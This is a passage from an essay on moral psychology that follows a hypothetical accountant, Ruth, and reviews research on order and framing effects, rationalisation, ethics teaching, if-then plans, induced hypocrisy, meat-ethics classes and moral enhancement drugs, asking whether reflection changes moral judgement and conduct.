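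Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked half the participants to reflect before answering. They made these participants wait at least fifteen seconds and encouraged them to think of arguments on both sides and imagine other versions of each case. This group spent a median of 98 seconds on the first case, compared with 49 for the rest. The researchers found no sign that reflection reduced the effect of order. Participants asked to reflect were less likely to rate the two cases alike (39% compared with 54%), but this is progress only if the cases really differ morally.

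Wording had a larger effect than order. Participants read about a disaster that would kill several hundred people and chose between saving some of them for certain and taking a gamble that might save everyone or no one. Among philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the options described how many would die, compared with 32% when the same options described how many would be saved.

Ethicists may resist some other biases better than laypeople do. Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann found in 2022 that which question the researchers focused on affected laypeople but not ethicists. However, the choice between the words "saved" and "die" still affected ethicists.

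Schwitzgebel and Cushman were surprised by their own results and still doubt that a leading expert on trolley problems would change her verdict depending on the order of the cases. Their doubt is reasonable, since a minute or two of thought is a weak test of reflection. But most people think about a moral question for only about that long before answering it, and Ruth will often have no more time than that.

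The order in which people judge cases may affect their judgements partly because they want to be consistent. The average rating for the switch rose from 3.2 when it came first to 4.2 when it came second, while the rating for the push moved only from 5.5 to 5.2. Someone who has just condemned pushing the hiker may feel obliged to condemn the switch as well. If she had started with the switch and approved of it, she would probably still have found the push too unpleasant to accept. She could respond in either of these ways without working out whether the two acts are morally alike.

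*You're allowed to be inconsistent*, an online essay, calls this "false consistency". In one of its examples, Carol says that a homeless person who steals $10,000 should get five years in prison. When someone asks about a rich banker who steals $10 million, she first thinks of about ten years, but then remembers her earlier answer and says life. If she changed her answer only to match the first one, she never considered whether five years was too harsh.

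The order of the cases may also influence which principles people accept, though the results conflict. The doctrine of double effect treats harming someone as a means to an end as worse than harming them as a side effect. In 2012, 62% of philosophers who read the switch case first later endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who read the push case first. In the follow-up, the figures were 59% and 62%, not a significant difference.

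### Reasons that come afterwards

A person can also produce reasons for a view she doesn't hold. Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg demonstrated this in 2012 with a paper survey that asked 160 volunteers how far they agreed with twelve moral statements, for instance about whether governments should be allowed to monitor people's email. When a volunteer turned the page, a strip of statements stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed another strip underneath. Two statements on the new strip had the opposite meaning, but the volunteer's ratings stayed the same.

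The researchers then asked the volunteers to read some statements aloud and explain their answers. 69% accepted at least one of the two reversals, and 53% at least once argued clearly for the opposite of what they had marked. Psychologists call this failure to notice a reversal "choice blindness".

A volunteer might reasonably accept a reversal, because she saw her own mark beside the statement and may not have cared much about the issue. But her arguments for the reversed statement could not have been the reasons for her original answer. People who explain their moral views fluently may therefore be making up the explanation as they go.

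This is a problem for Ruth, because her written record may tempt her to defend what she said in January. When she revisits a case, she should answer it again before looking at her old answer.

Other people can't find reasons for their moral judgements at all. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues told participants about Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister who have sex once while on holiday. They use contraception, enjoy it and keep it secret. Many participants said the siblings were wrong to have sex and mentioned dangers the story had ruled out, such as having a disabled child. When the interviewer pointed this out, they kept their judgement but could not say why. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding and took it as evidence that moral judgements usually come from intuition, with reasons added later.

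Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) objected in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* that many readers don't believe the act is harmless. A reader who thinks the siblings are likely to damage their relationship has a reason to disapprove, even if an interviewer tells her that this didn't happen. Her reason also applies to the siblings' decision, because they could not be sure beforehand that everything would turn out well. The objection seems strong, though it may not explain every case in which someone runs out of reasons.

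Dumbfounding also differs from inconsistency. Someone can condemn the siblings, have no idea why, and contradict nothing else she believes. An interviewer who presses her for an immediate answer gives her little chance to find a principle that explains her verdict.

Asking people for reasons can affect their judgements as well as their explanations. PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* describes three experiments in which people who thought about their reasons were more sensitive to moral norms than people who relied on intuition. They were more likely to oppose acts that cause harm and to support acts that prevent it. The effect on how people weighed costs and benefits varied between experiments. But a person can give norms more weight and still apply them inconsistently.

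### What courses in philosophy change

A semester gives people far more time to reflect than an experiment does. *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition* (Oktar, Lerner and colleagues, 2023) compared 137 Princeton students in an introductory ethics course with 62 who were not taking it. Both groups rated practices such as eating meat, abortion and the death penalty on a seven-point scale at the start and end of the semester.

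Across twelve issues the course covered, the ethics students' views moved about a quarter of a point further than the other students' views. These students were also more likely to switch sides. The ones who came to rely less on intuition tended to change their views more. Relying more on deliberation was associated with greater confidence, but not with changing one's mind.

The students chose their own courses and reported their own reliance on intuition, so these connections may not be causal. The study also measured how far views moved, not whether they fitted together better. The finding about confidence is still awkward for Rawls's method, because he discards judgements that people make hesitantly. If deliberation makes people more confident in views they would have kept anyway, a judgement can meet Rawls's standard without having improved.

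Another group of researchers tested 226 philosophy and cognitive science undergraduates at the University of Warsaw up to seven times over three and a half years, using ten well-known thought experiments. The philosophy students' answers changed on six of them. The biggest changes were on two puzzles about knowledge that the students had just discussed in class, and their answers moved towards the textbook view. Their answers changed much less on another puzzle about knowledge, which the course did not cover.

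The changes in ethics were smaller and less stable. In a story by Judith Jarvis Thomson, a person wakes up connected to a violinist who will die if she disconnects herself. During their ethics course, the philosophy students became more inclined to think that she has a duty to stay connected, the opposite of what Thomson argued. By the next semester they had moved back. Their answers about whether to plug into a machine that provides pleasant experiences did not change significantly.

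The researchers thought the students had mostly adopted particular verdicts from their teachers rather than acquired a general skill in judging cases. Their evidence supports this fairly well, although the cognitive science students also took some philosophy, and three years may be too short for expertise to develop. Nobody seems to have repeated the study.

Studying philosophy may still help people reason. Prinzing and Vazquez found that philosophers are on average better at logic, more reflective and more open-minded than other people, but they found no good evidence that philosophy was the cause. *Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers* provides such evidence from the records of more than half a million American undergraduates. Better reasoning would help Ruth find contradictions in her views, but it would also help her explain them away.

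### What a better experiment would measure

No one appears to have run a controlled trial of reflective equilibrium. Such a trial would randomly assign people to spend several weeks either working back and forth between cases, principles and opposing arguments or doing something else. *Fallible but improvable* comes closest, but its participants only compared paired cases and gave their second answers in the same short session.

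If participants in a trial judge the same cases again at the end, they can appear more consistent simply by remembering and repeating their earlier answers. Reading about the same wrongdoing several times can also change how people judge it. Researchers should therefore use new cases that raise the same moral issues, and present them weeks later in a different order.

They should also present the new cases one at a time. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues found in six studies with 719 people that which of two acts people judge morally better can depend on whether they consider the acts together or separately, and on how the researchers ask. Someone who is consistent when she sees two cases together may therefore be inconsistent when she sees them a month apart, as Ruth would.

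To catch rationalisation, the researchers could ask each participant to write down her principles before she sees the new cases. Someone who doesn't know her verdicts could then use these principles to predict them. If these predictions are no more accurate than ones made before the exercise, she may have learned only to explain her verdicts better after reaching them.

People can also look consistent by avoiding the conflict. A participant might answer "it depends" to every hard case, or give every case the same rating. The researchers could count the "it depends" answers and include pairs that differ in ways the participant has already said are important. Suppose that, by her own standards, she should treat five pairs alike and five differently. If she gives every case a 3, she will get only the first five pairs right.

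All participants should also judge the same set of cases twice before the exercise begins. People's moral judgements change over time even without new reasons, and the researchers need to know how much of this change to expect.

In *Fallible but improvable*, seeing cases together had a benefit of about 0.27 standard deviations. A trial would need roughly 215 people in each group at the end to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. If two-thirds dropped out, as in the experiments by Horne and colleagues, it would have to start with about 650 in each group.

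Ruth can try a small version of this test on herself. She could write down when she thinks friendship excuses silence and give this to a friend. A month later, the friend would make up six new cases and use what she wrote to predict her verdicts. If most of the predictions are wrong, Ruth has either changed her mind or not yet accurately described what she believes.

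## Whether people can bring their conduct into line

However Ruth approaches the question, she concludes that she ought to report a colleague who steals thousands from the firm. If she still keeps quiet six times in ten, the gap between her judgment and her conduct is as wide as it was before she started reflecting. Psychologists have tested several ways of getting people to do what they already think they should, but mostly on things like exercise, diet, smoking and saving water, which are quite different from reporting a colleague you are friendly with.

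They usually report the results as d, the difference between the average scores of people who got some kind of help and people who didn't, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much people vary). By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Suppose Ruth's willingness to act varies between occasions along a bell curve, and she acts whenever it is above a certain level. A method with an effect of d would move the whole curve up by d standard deviations.

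| Effect (d) | Chance of breaking a promise | Chance of keeping quiet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| 0.65 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The conversion is rough, because d describes differences between people and Ruth is comparing occasions in her own life. But it suggests that her plans were optimistic, because the improvements she expected from the diary and from preparing to report would each require a d of about 0.77, larger than any of the average effects on behaviour below.

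### Stronger intentions

Ruth could start by resolving more firmly to report people, but her behaviour may change less than her intention. For *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006), Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran collected 47 experiments that had strengthened people's intentions. The average effect was 0.66 on intentions but only 0.36 on behaviour. In *The Intention-Behavior Gap*, they write that statistical simulations also suggest that changing intentions does not guarantee that behaviour will change.

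Even 0.36 probably overstates how much intentions affect behaviour. Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, point out that Webb and Sheeran also looked at 15 experiments that barely changed intentions, with an average effect of 0.07, but still improved behaviour by 0.20. If the other 47 experiments would have achieved that much without changing anyone's intentions, the stronger intentions added only 0.16. But the two sets may have differed in other ways, and the experiments that changed intentions most tended to change behaviour most.

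Later reviews report different effects. In 11 experiments on exercise, the effect was 0.45 on intentions but only 0.15 on behaviour. In 25 experiments on exercise and healthy eating, it was 0.64 on intentions and 0.41 on behaviour. Attempts to change people's attitudes, meaning how good or bad they think an act is, had similar effects of 0.47 on attitudes and 0.38 on behaviour. These attempts are the nearest comparison to Ruth revising her judgement.

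Changes in attitude have less effect on things people do often, such as eating, than on things they do rarely, such as going for cancer screening. They also have more effect when the aim is to do more of something rather than less. Both findings are mildly encouraging about reporting, which is rare and requires Ruth to act, but less encouraging about promises.

An intention also has to last until it is time to act. Conner and Norman describe research in which the correlation between intention and behaviour was 0.60 among people whose intentions stayed stable and 0.27 among people whose intentions wavered. Intentions to eat healthily predicted changes in diet six years later, especially if they had held steady over the first six months. But people with steady intentions may differ from others in many ways, so this doesn't prove that steadying an intention would make someone more likely to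 act on it.

Conner and Norman also report that intentions predict behaviour better when they are based on how much a person expects to regret not acting. Ruth could therefore imagine reading next year that the colleague had kept stealing and the firm had laid people off. She would probably feel that regret eventually anyway, but imagining it now means it can affect her choice.

### Plans for a particular moment

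Implementation intentions, or if-then plans, are more specific and have a larger effect. Each one specifies a situation and what the person will do when it arises. Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011) explain that the plan links the two in advance, so that the situation prompts the act. Ruth might decide, "If I find a false receipt, I will email the finance director before I leave my desk." She then has less to work out while she is thinking about lunch with Jane.

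*Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement*, by Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran, pooled 94 tests of whether planning how to act helps people reach their goals. The tests had more than 8,000 participants, and the average effect was 0.65 standard deviations. In a 2024 analysis of 642 tests, the effects ranged from 0.27 to 0.66, depending on whether researchers measured thoughts, feelings or behaviour. Plans worked better when they took the form "if this happens, I will do that", when people rehearsed them, and when people were already highly motivated.

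The last condition means a plan is better suited to weakness of will than to doubt. If Ruth is fully convinced she ought to report a thief but tends to put it off, a plan may help a lot. If part of her thinks friendship is a good excuse, she will probably find a reason why this receipt is different.

The effect seems to fade somewhat. In a 2013 review of 26 studies of exercise, Ariane Bélanger-Gravel and colleagues estimated it at 0.31 when the programmes ended and 0.24 at later follow-ups. Ruth may have to wait two years to use her plan, so she should probably rehearse it every few months.

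She also can't expect the plan to carry over to many other situations. It works by tying an act to a cue, and a plan about receipts gives her no cue when somebody claims overtime they didn't work. She could instead choose a cue that most of these situations share, such as her own excuse: "If I catch myself thinking that this is none of my business, I will write down what I saw." That would cover more cases, but only if she notices the thought.

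### Practice and habit

A person who does the same thing in the same setting many times may no longer need a plan, because the setting starts to prompt the act with little thought. In 2010 Phillippa Lally and colleagues asked 96 people to choose something to eat, drink or do every day after a regular cue, such as breakfast. The act took between 18 and 254 days to become about as automatic as it was going to get, with a median of 66. Missing a single day made little difference.

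If a habit takes 66 repetitions to form, Ruth, who makes fifty promises a year, would need about 16 months to make a habit of keeping them. She could more quickly build a daily habit that helps her keep them, such as checking her diary at breakfast. The need to report a colleague comes up once every two years, so making a habit of that would take 132 years.

She could practise something similar that comes up more often, such as objecting when a colleague rounds up a mileage claim. It is uncertain whether this would make her braver about theft. Ferguson (2024) reviews research on how one moral act affects the next. A good deed might encourage people to be consistent and do more good, or it might make them feel entitled to a lapse, which psychologists call moral licensing.

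Licensing would be a problem for anyone who starts with small things, but the evidence for it is weaker than it once looked. Journals tend to publish positive results, and when researchers corrected for this, one method left no licensing effect and another left an effect of 0.18. Ruth therefore probably won't treat her objections about mileage as much of an excuse to ignore theft, but these results don't show that the objections will prepare her to report it.

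### Removing the later choice

Ruth can choose in advance instead of trying to choose better under pressure. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Someone who believes she should give away a tenth of her income can set up a payment that leaves her account on payday, before she sees the money.

Most such arrangements penalize the wrong choice instead of preventing it. In the Philippines, Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered smokers a savings account and said they would lose the money in it if they failed a nicotine test six months later. Only 11% accepted. Yet smokers who received the offer, whether or not they accepted it, were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than smokers who didn't. If the whole benefit went to the people who signed up, it raised their chance of passing by about 27 points.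 The difference remained in a surprise test at one year, six months after the money stopped being at risk.

The main weakness of commitment devices is that few people use them. A person has to want to change enough to restrict her own future choices, and has to admit that she might otherwise fail. Admitting this is harder when the failing is moral. An employee who asked her firm to check that she reports fraud, for example, would be telling it that she can't be trusted to do so.

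Ruth could avoid that by proposing that a second person check every claim over £500, so that she would rarely be the only one who knew about a false claim. Like staying away from the accounts, this wouldn't change her disposition, but it would probably stop the theft.

The arrangement does nothing for cases it doesn't cover, and it can enforce a mistaken standard as firmly as a correct one. If Ruth had set up automatic reporting in January, it would have reported Jane for a £12 claim she had already repaid.

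A pledge is milder because the person can still break it. Across 121 articles with almost 92,000 participants, people who signed an honesty pledge or took an oath behaved more honestly, with an effect of 0.27. People who felt committed to another person or a group behaved less honestly, with an effect of 0.17. Ruth never reports her friends, so her loyalty to them would work against an honesty pledge. She might do better to make the pledge before she makes friends in the accounts department.

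### Stating a standard and recalling one's failures

Psychologists have tested a procedure called induced hypocrisy, which resembles the first steps of Ruth's list. A person recommends a good behaviour to others, then recalls times when she didn't do it herself. The contradiction is supposed to make her uncomfortable enough to change.

Dickerson, Thibodeau and colleagues (1992), in *Using Cognitive Dissonance to Encourage Water Conservation*, ran an experiment with 80 women who swam at a campus pool. They reminded some of the women that they had sometimes wasted water in the shower, got others to make a public appeal for shorter showers, did both with a third group, and did neither with the rest. Another researcher then discreetly timed the women's showers.

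Stanford SPARQ's *Revealing Hypocrisy Boosts Water Conservation* reports that women who took neither step showered for about five minutes on average, those who took only one for about four, and those who took both for about three and a half. Either step alone therefore produced most of the saving, and the contradiction between the two added perhaps half a minute. With about twenty women in each group, that half minute is hard to distinguish from chance.

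Dickerson and colleagues expected the change to last longer than one produced by ordinary persuasion. When people notice that they have broken their own standard, their reason to change comes from themselves rather than from someone else's argument, which the next argument might overturn. This is plausible, but they timed only one shower per person, so they could not test whether the change lasted.

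In 1994 Jeff Stone and colleagues used the same method to encourage students to use condoms. More than four-fifths of the students who recommended condoms and recalled their own lapses bought some, compared with half or fewer in the other groups. Stone later gave students who had been through the procedure a chance to donate to a homeless shelter. Most donated when that was the only option, but most bought condoms when those were also available.

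People seem to prefer to fix the fault they have just noticed, but will do another good deed instead if they can't. After listing her broken promises, Ruth might give £20 to charity and feel better without keeping any of them. She should do the exercise when she has a promise to keep that afternoon.

*Three Decades of Research on Induced Hypocrisy* (Priolo, Pelt and colleagues, 2019) pooled 29 published and nine unpublished studies of a procedure in which people recommend a behaviour and then recall their own failures to follow it. The procedure made people more likely to intend the behaviour and to do it. Too few studies had measured discomfort to show whether it was the cause. Recalling failures without first recommending anything also seemed to work.

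A later comparison of 35 studies found a moderate effect when researchers had made the standard prominent in the first step, and a weak effect or none when they hadn't. This may still be compatible with the previous result if people who already have the standard firmly in mind don't need reminding of it. Ruth wrote hers down months ago, so she should probably reread it before she thinks about her failures.

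Only a minority of hypocrisy studies measured behaviour, according to Mauduy, Priolo and colleagues in *When combining injunctive and descriptive norms strengthens the hypocrisy effect*. Most asked people what they intended to do, which is limited evidence about conduct because the procedure is meant to close the gap between intentions and behaviour. National Elf Service's *Cognitive dissonance and positive health behaviours* summarises a review of health studies that reached largely positive conclusions but called for objective measures and longer follow-ups.

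In a study that measured behaviour, Mauduy and colleagues told some French students that most of their fellow students disapproved of discriminating against French people of foreign origin, told others that most didn't discriminate, and told a third group both. The students then recalled occasions when they had avoided, criticised or stared at a foreign person. Afterwards they played an online ball-tossing game with what they believed were three other students, one of them black. Those who had heard both facts discriminated less in the game, and offered more time to an anti-discrimination group, than those who had heard only one.

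But all of these students recalled their failures, so the extra benefit of hearing both facts may have had nothing to do with hypocrisy. People often behave better when they learn that others do. The researchers also left out five students who couldn't recall any failures, which could have affected the results because the study had only 80 students in four groups.

*Social Norm Deviation as a Process Underlying the Induced-Hypocrisy Effect* reports five experiments with 774 people. The more strongly participants believed that society expected a behaviour, the further they thought they had fallen short and the more they changed. So if everyone at Ruth's firm thinks that decent people keep quiet, recalling her silence may not bother her much, even though it breaks her own rule.

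Stone told Medical Xpress (2008) that discomfort can lead people to change their attitude instead of improving their behaviour, and "say that what they did was not so bad." In two experiments, people argued in favour of recycling, and researchers then identified them personally with their failures to recycle. This did not get them to recycle more, and in the second experiment they came to think recycling was less important.

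Ruth could use the same shortcut on her promises. The recycling experiments suggest that people are more likely to take it when the accusation feels personal, so she might learn more from listing her failures privately than from hearing a colleague read them out. Stanford SPARQ adds that the procedure works only on people who already care about the standard. The swimmers, for example, had all said they favoured saving water.

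*Doubts about the theory.* Induced hypocrisy comes from research on cognitive dissonance, and another well-known experiment from that research has failed to replicate. In it, people write an essay against their own opinion. Those who feel they chose to write it are supposed to move towards the essay's position more than those who had no choice. A team led by David Vaidis and Willem Sleegers repeated this with 4,898 people in 39 laboratories. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, people's attitudes changed whether or not they had a choice.

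The result doesn't refute induced hypocrisy, which asks people to argue for something they believe. But *When Replication Fails*, the team's reply to commentators, reports that studies across the field had tended to be too small. Nobody appears to have tested induced hypocrisy in a study nearly as large as the team's, so its effect may well be smaller than the published average.

### A class on eating meat

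These methods mostly try to change what people do without changing what they think. A philosophy class starts with their views, and their conduct may not follow. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, tested whether students' conduct does change. Before the study, Cokelet and Singer expected students who studied the ethics of meat to buy much less meat, while Schwitzgebel expected no detectable difference.

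The researchers divided 1,332 students in four large philosophy courses in California into two groups. One group read an article in which James Rachels argues that enjoying the taste of meat doesn't justify the suffering of factory-farmed animals. They then discussed it for fifty minutes and could watch a short film about factory farms. The other group did the same with an article by Singer about giving to charity. Assignment was only partly random because students chose their own discussion sections, though they couldn't have known which topic each section would cover.

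About a week later, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. The researchers also obtained campus food receipts for 495 of the students. In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023) repeated the study with 730 students. They found receipts for only 113 of them, whom they compared with 226 students from outside the courses. The table shows how many purchases of at least $4.99, roughly the price of a meal, contained meat.

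| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First study, meat class | 52% | 45% |
| First study, charity class | 52% | 52% |
| Second study, meat class | 51% | 42% |
| Second study, other students | 52% | 53% |

Schwitzgebel had been wrong. The changes were modest, but they followed about an hour of teaching, and the students didn't know that anybody would look at their receipts. Few students seem to have become vegetarian, but many apparently bought a little less meat. Among the students in the first study with enough receipts to judge, only one clearly stopped buying meat after the class.

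The first study also gave students a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant with a well-advertised vegan menu. In each group, only 10% of those who used it chose a meal without meat. So few students used their vouchers that the study can't rule out a small effect, but this result counts somewhat against the others.

Students in the first study may have bought less meat because they were following the example of their teaching assistants, since all those who taught the meat sections were vegetarians. But in the second study most of the assistants ate meat, and meat purchases fell by about as much. Half of the sections watched the film. Among purchases of any size, the share that included meat fell from 30% to 21% in those sections and from 30% to 25% in the others, though the second fall was barely statistically significant. Reading and discussion may therefore be enough to reduce meat purchases,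 but the film probably helps.

Classmates may also influence what people do. At the end of each session in the second study, students could anonymously pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours, and 39% did. The share ranged from 5% to 79% across sections. In one room, a student stood up and announced they would pledge, which seemed to encourage others. A third of those who answered a later questionnaire said they had made and kept the pledge.

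Schwitzgebel and colleagues saw no sign that the effect faded over several weeks, but they had few receipts from later on. Andrew Jalil and colleagues followed 215 economics students, some of whom heard a talk about meat's effects on the climate and health, while the rest heard one about inequality. In the first group, meat fell from 58% to 54% of purchases, then returned to about its old level by the end of the academic year. But in 2023 the same researchers reported a reduction that lasted three years. It isn't clear which result is more typical.

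In the charity classes, students who read Singer's argument against spending money on luxuries agreed less than the other students that they planned to avoid expensive luxuries, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. This hints that studying the argument made them less willing to follow it. They may have resented it, or only then realised how much they would have to give up.

Students' opinions about the ethics of eating meat only weakly predicted what they bought. In the first study, the correlation between thinking meat unethical and buying it was −0.13, and the correlation between saying they planned to avoid meat and buying it was only −0.22. In the second, 20% of purchases by students who called meat unethical included meat, compared with 26% of purchases by those who didn't.

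A class like this can make people behave better without making them more consistent, because a student who comes to believe that eating meat is wrong but still buys it is now acting against her beliefs. After the second class, 98 of 1,074 purchases, or 9%, were meat bought by someone who thought that eating factory-farmed meat was unethical. Before the class, 37% of students thought so. If they made 37% of the purchases and bought meat in a quarter of them, such purchases made up about 9% of the total then too. On these rough figures, the animals were better off, but the students were about as consistent as before.

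### How ethics professors behave

Professors of ethics spend decades on philosophy, so if reflection improves conduct, they should behave better than other professors. Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust compared the two groups on many measures. According to a summary by Schwitzgebel and colleagues, ethicists were no better at answering students' emails, giving to charity, donating blood, voting and taking part in politics, or keeping in touch with their mothers. They were also no less likely to steal library books, litter, behave rudely at conferences or, in 1930s Germany, join the Nazi party.

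The ethicists had stricter views on eating meat than other professors but similar habits. In Schwitzgebel and Rust's survey, 60% of ethicists said that regularly eating mammals is morally bad, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. But 37% of the ethicists had eaten mammal meat at their last evening meal, compared with 45% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. These self-reports suggest that many ethicists, unlike most of the other professors, eat mammals despite considering it morally bad.

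These comparisons can't show what studying ethics does to a particular person. People who worry about their own behaviour might be drawn to the subject, and might have behaved worse without it. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest two other ways to reconcile the findings on professors with those on students. Professors may have made any changes they were going to make when they were undergraduates. Or people may mostly copy those around them, so that a class changes a student's idea of what her peers do, while a professor keeps the same colleagues.

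If the second explanation is right, who Ruth spends time with could matter more than more reflection would. She could get to know the colleague who has reported someone and still has friends.

### Drugs that change moral motives

Some philosophers want scientists to look for real versions of the imaginary pills in Ruth's pill test. In 2008 Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that technology is giving small groups the power to kill enormous numbers of people, while human moral psychology still suits life in small communities. People care a lot about those close to them and little about strangers or the distant future. Persson and Savulescu thought moral education works too slowly to fix this, so researchers should look for biomedical ways to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. They also argued that if such treatments were safe and effective, there would be strong reasons to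 make them compulsory.

The philosopher John Harris objected that people who can't choose to do wrong deserve no credit for doing right. Persson and Savulescu answered that some people are naturally more altruistic than others and are no less free. This is a good reply as long as a treatment only makes people care more, as Ruth's upbringing presumably did.

Nicholas Agar's 2015 objection is more troubling in practice. He argued that good moral judgement depends on a balance between several capacities, such as empathy and reasoning. A drug is likely to strengthen one without the others, and someone with far more empathy than usual might judge worse than before. Agar was less worried about treating people who lack an ordinary capacity, because raising it to a normal level would restore the balance.

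In a 2010 experiment, Molly Crockett and colleagues gave healthy volunteers a single dose of citalopram, an antidepressant. The volunteers became less willing to approve of harming one person to save several, and less likely to reject unfair offers in a game where a rejection leaves both players with nothing. The drug seems to have made them more reluctant to hurt anyone, including people who had treated them unfairly.

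Persson and Savulescu wanted to strengthen justice along with altruism, so they could accept Agar's point and say that citalopram is the wrong drug. But nobody has found the right one, and no trial has shown that a drug makes healthy people behave better over a period of years. If Ruth took citalopram to become a better person, she might find it even harder to report Jane.
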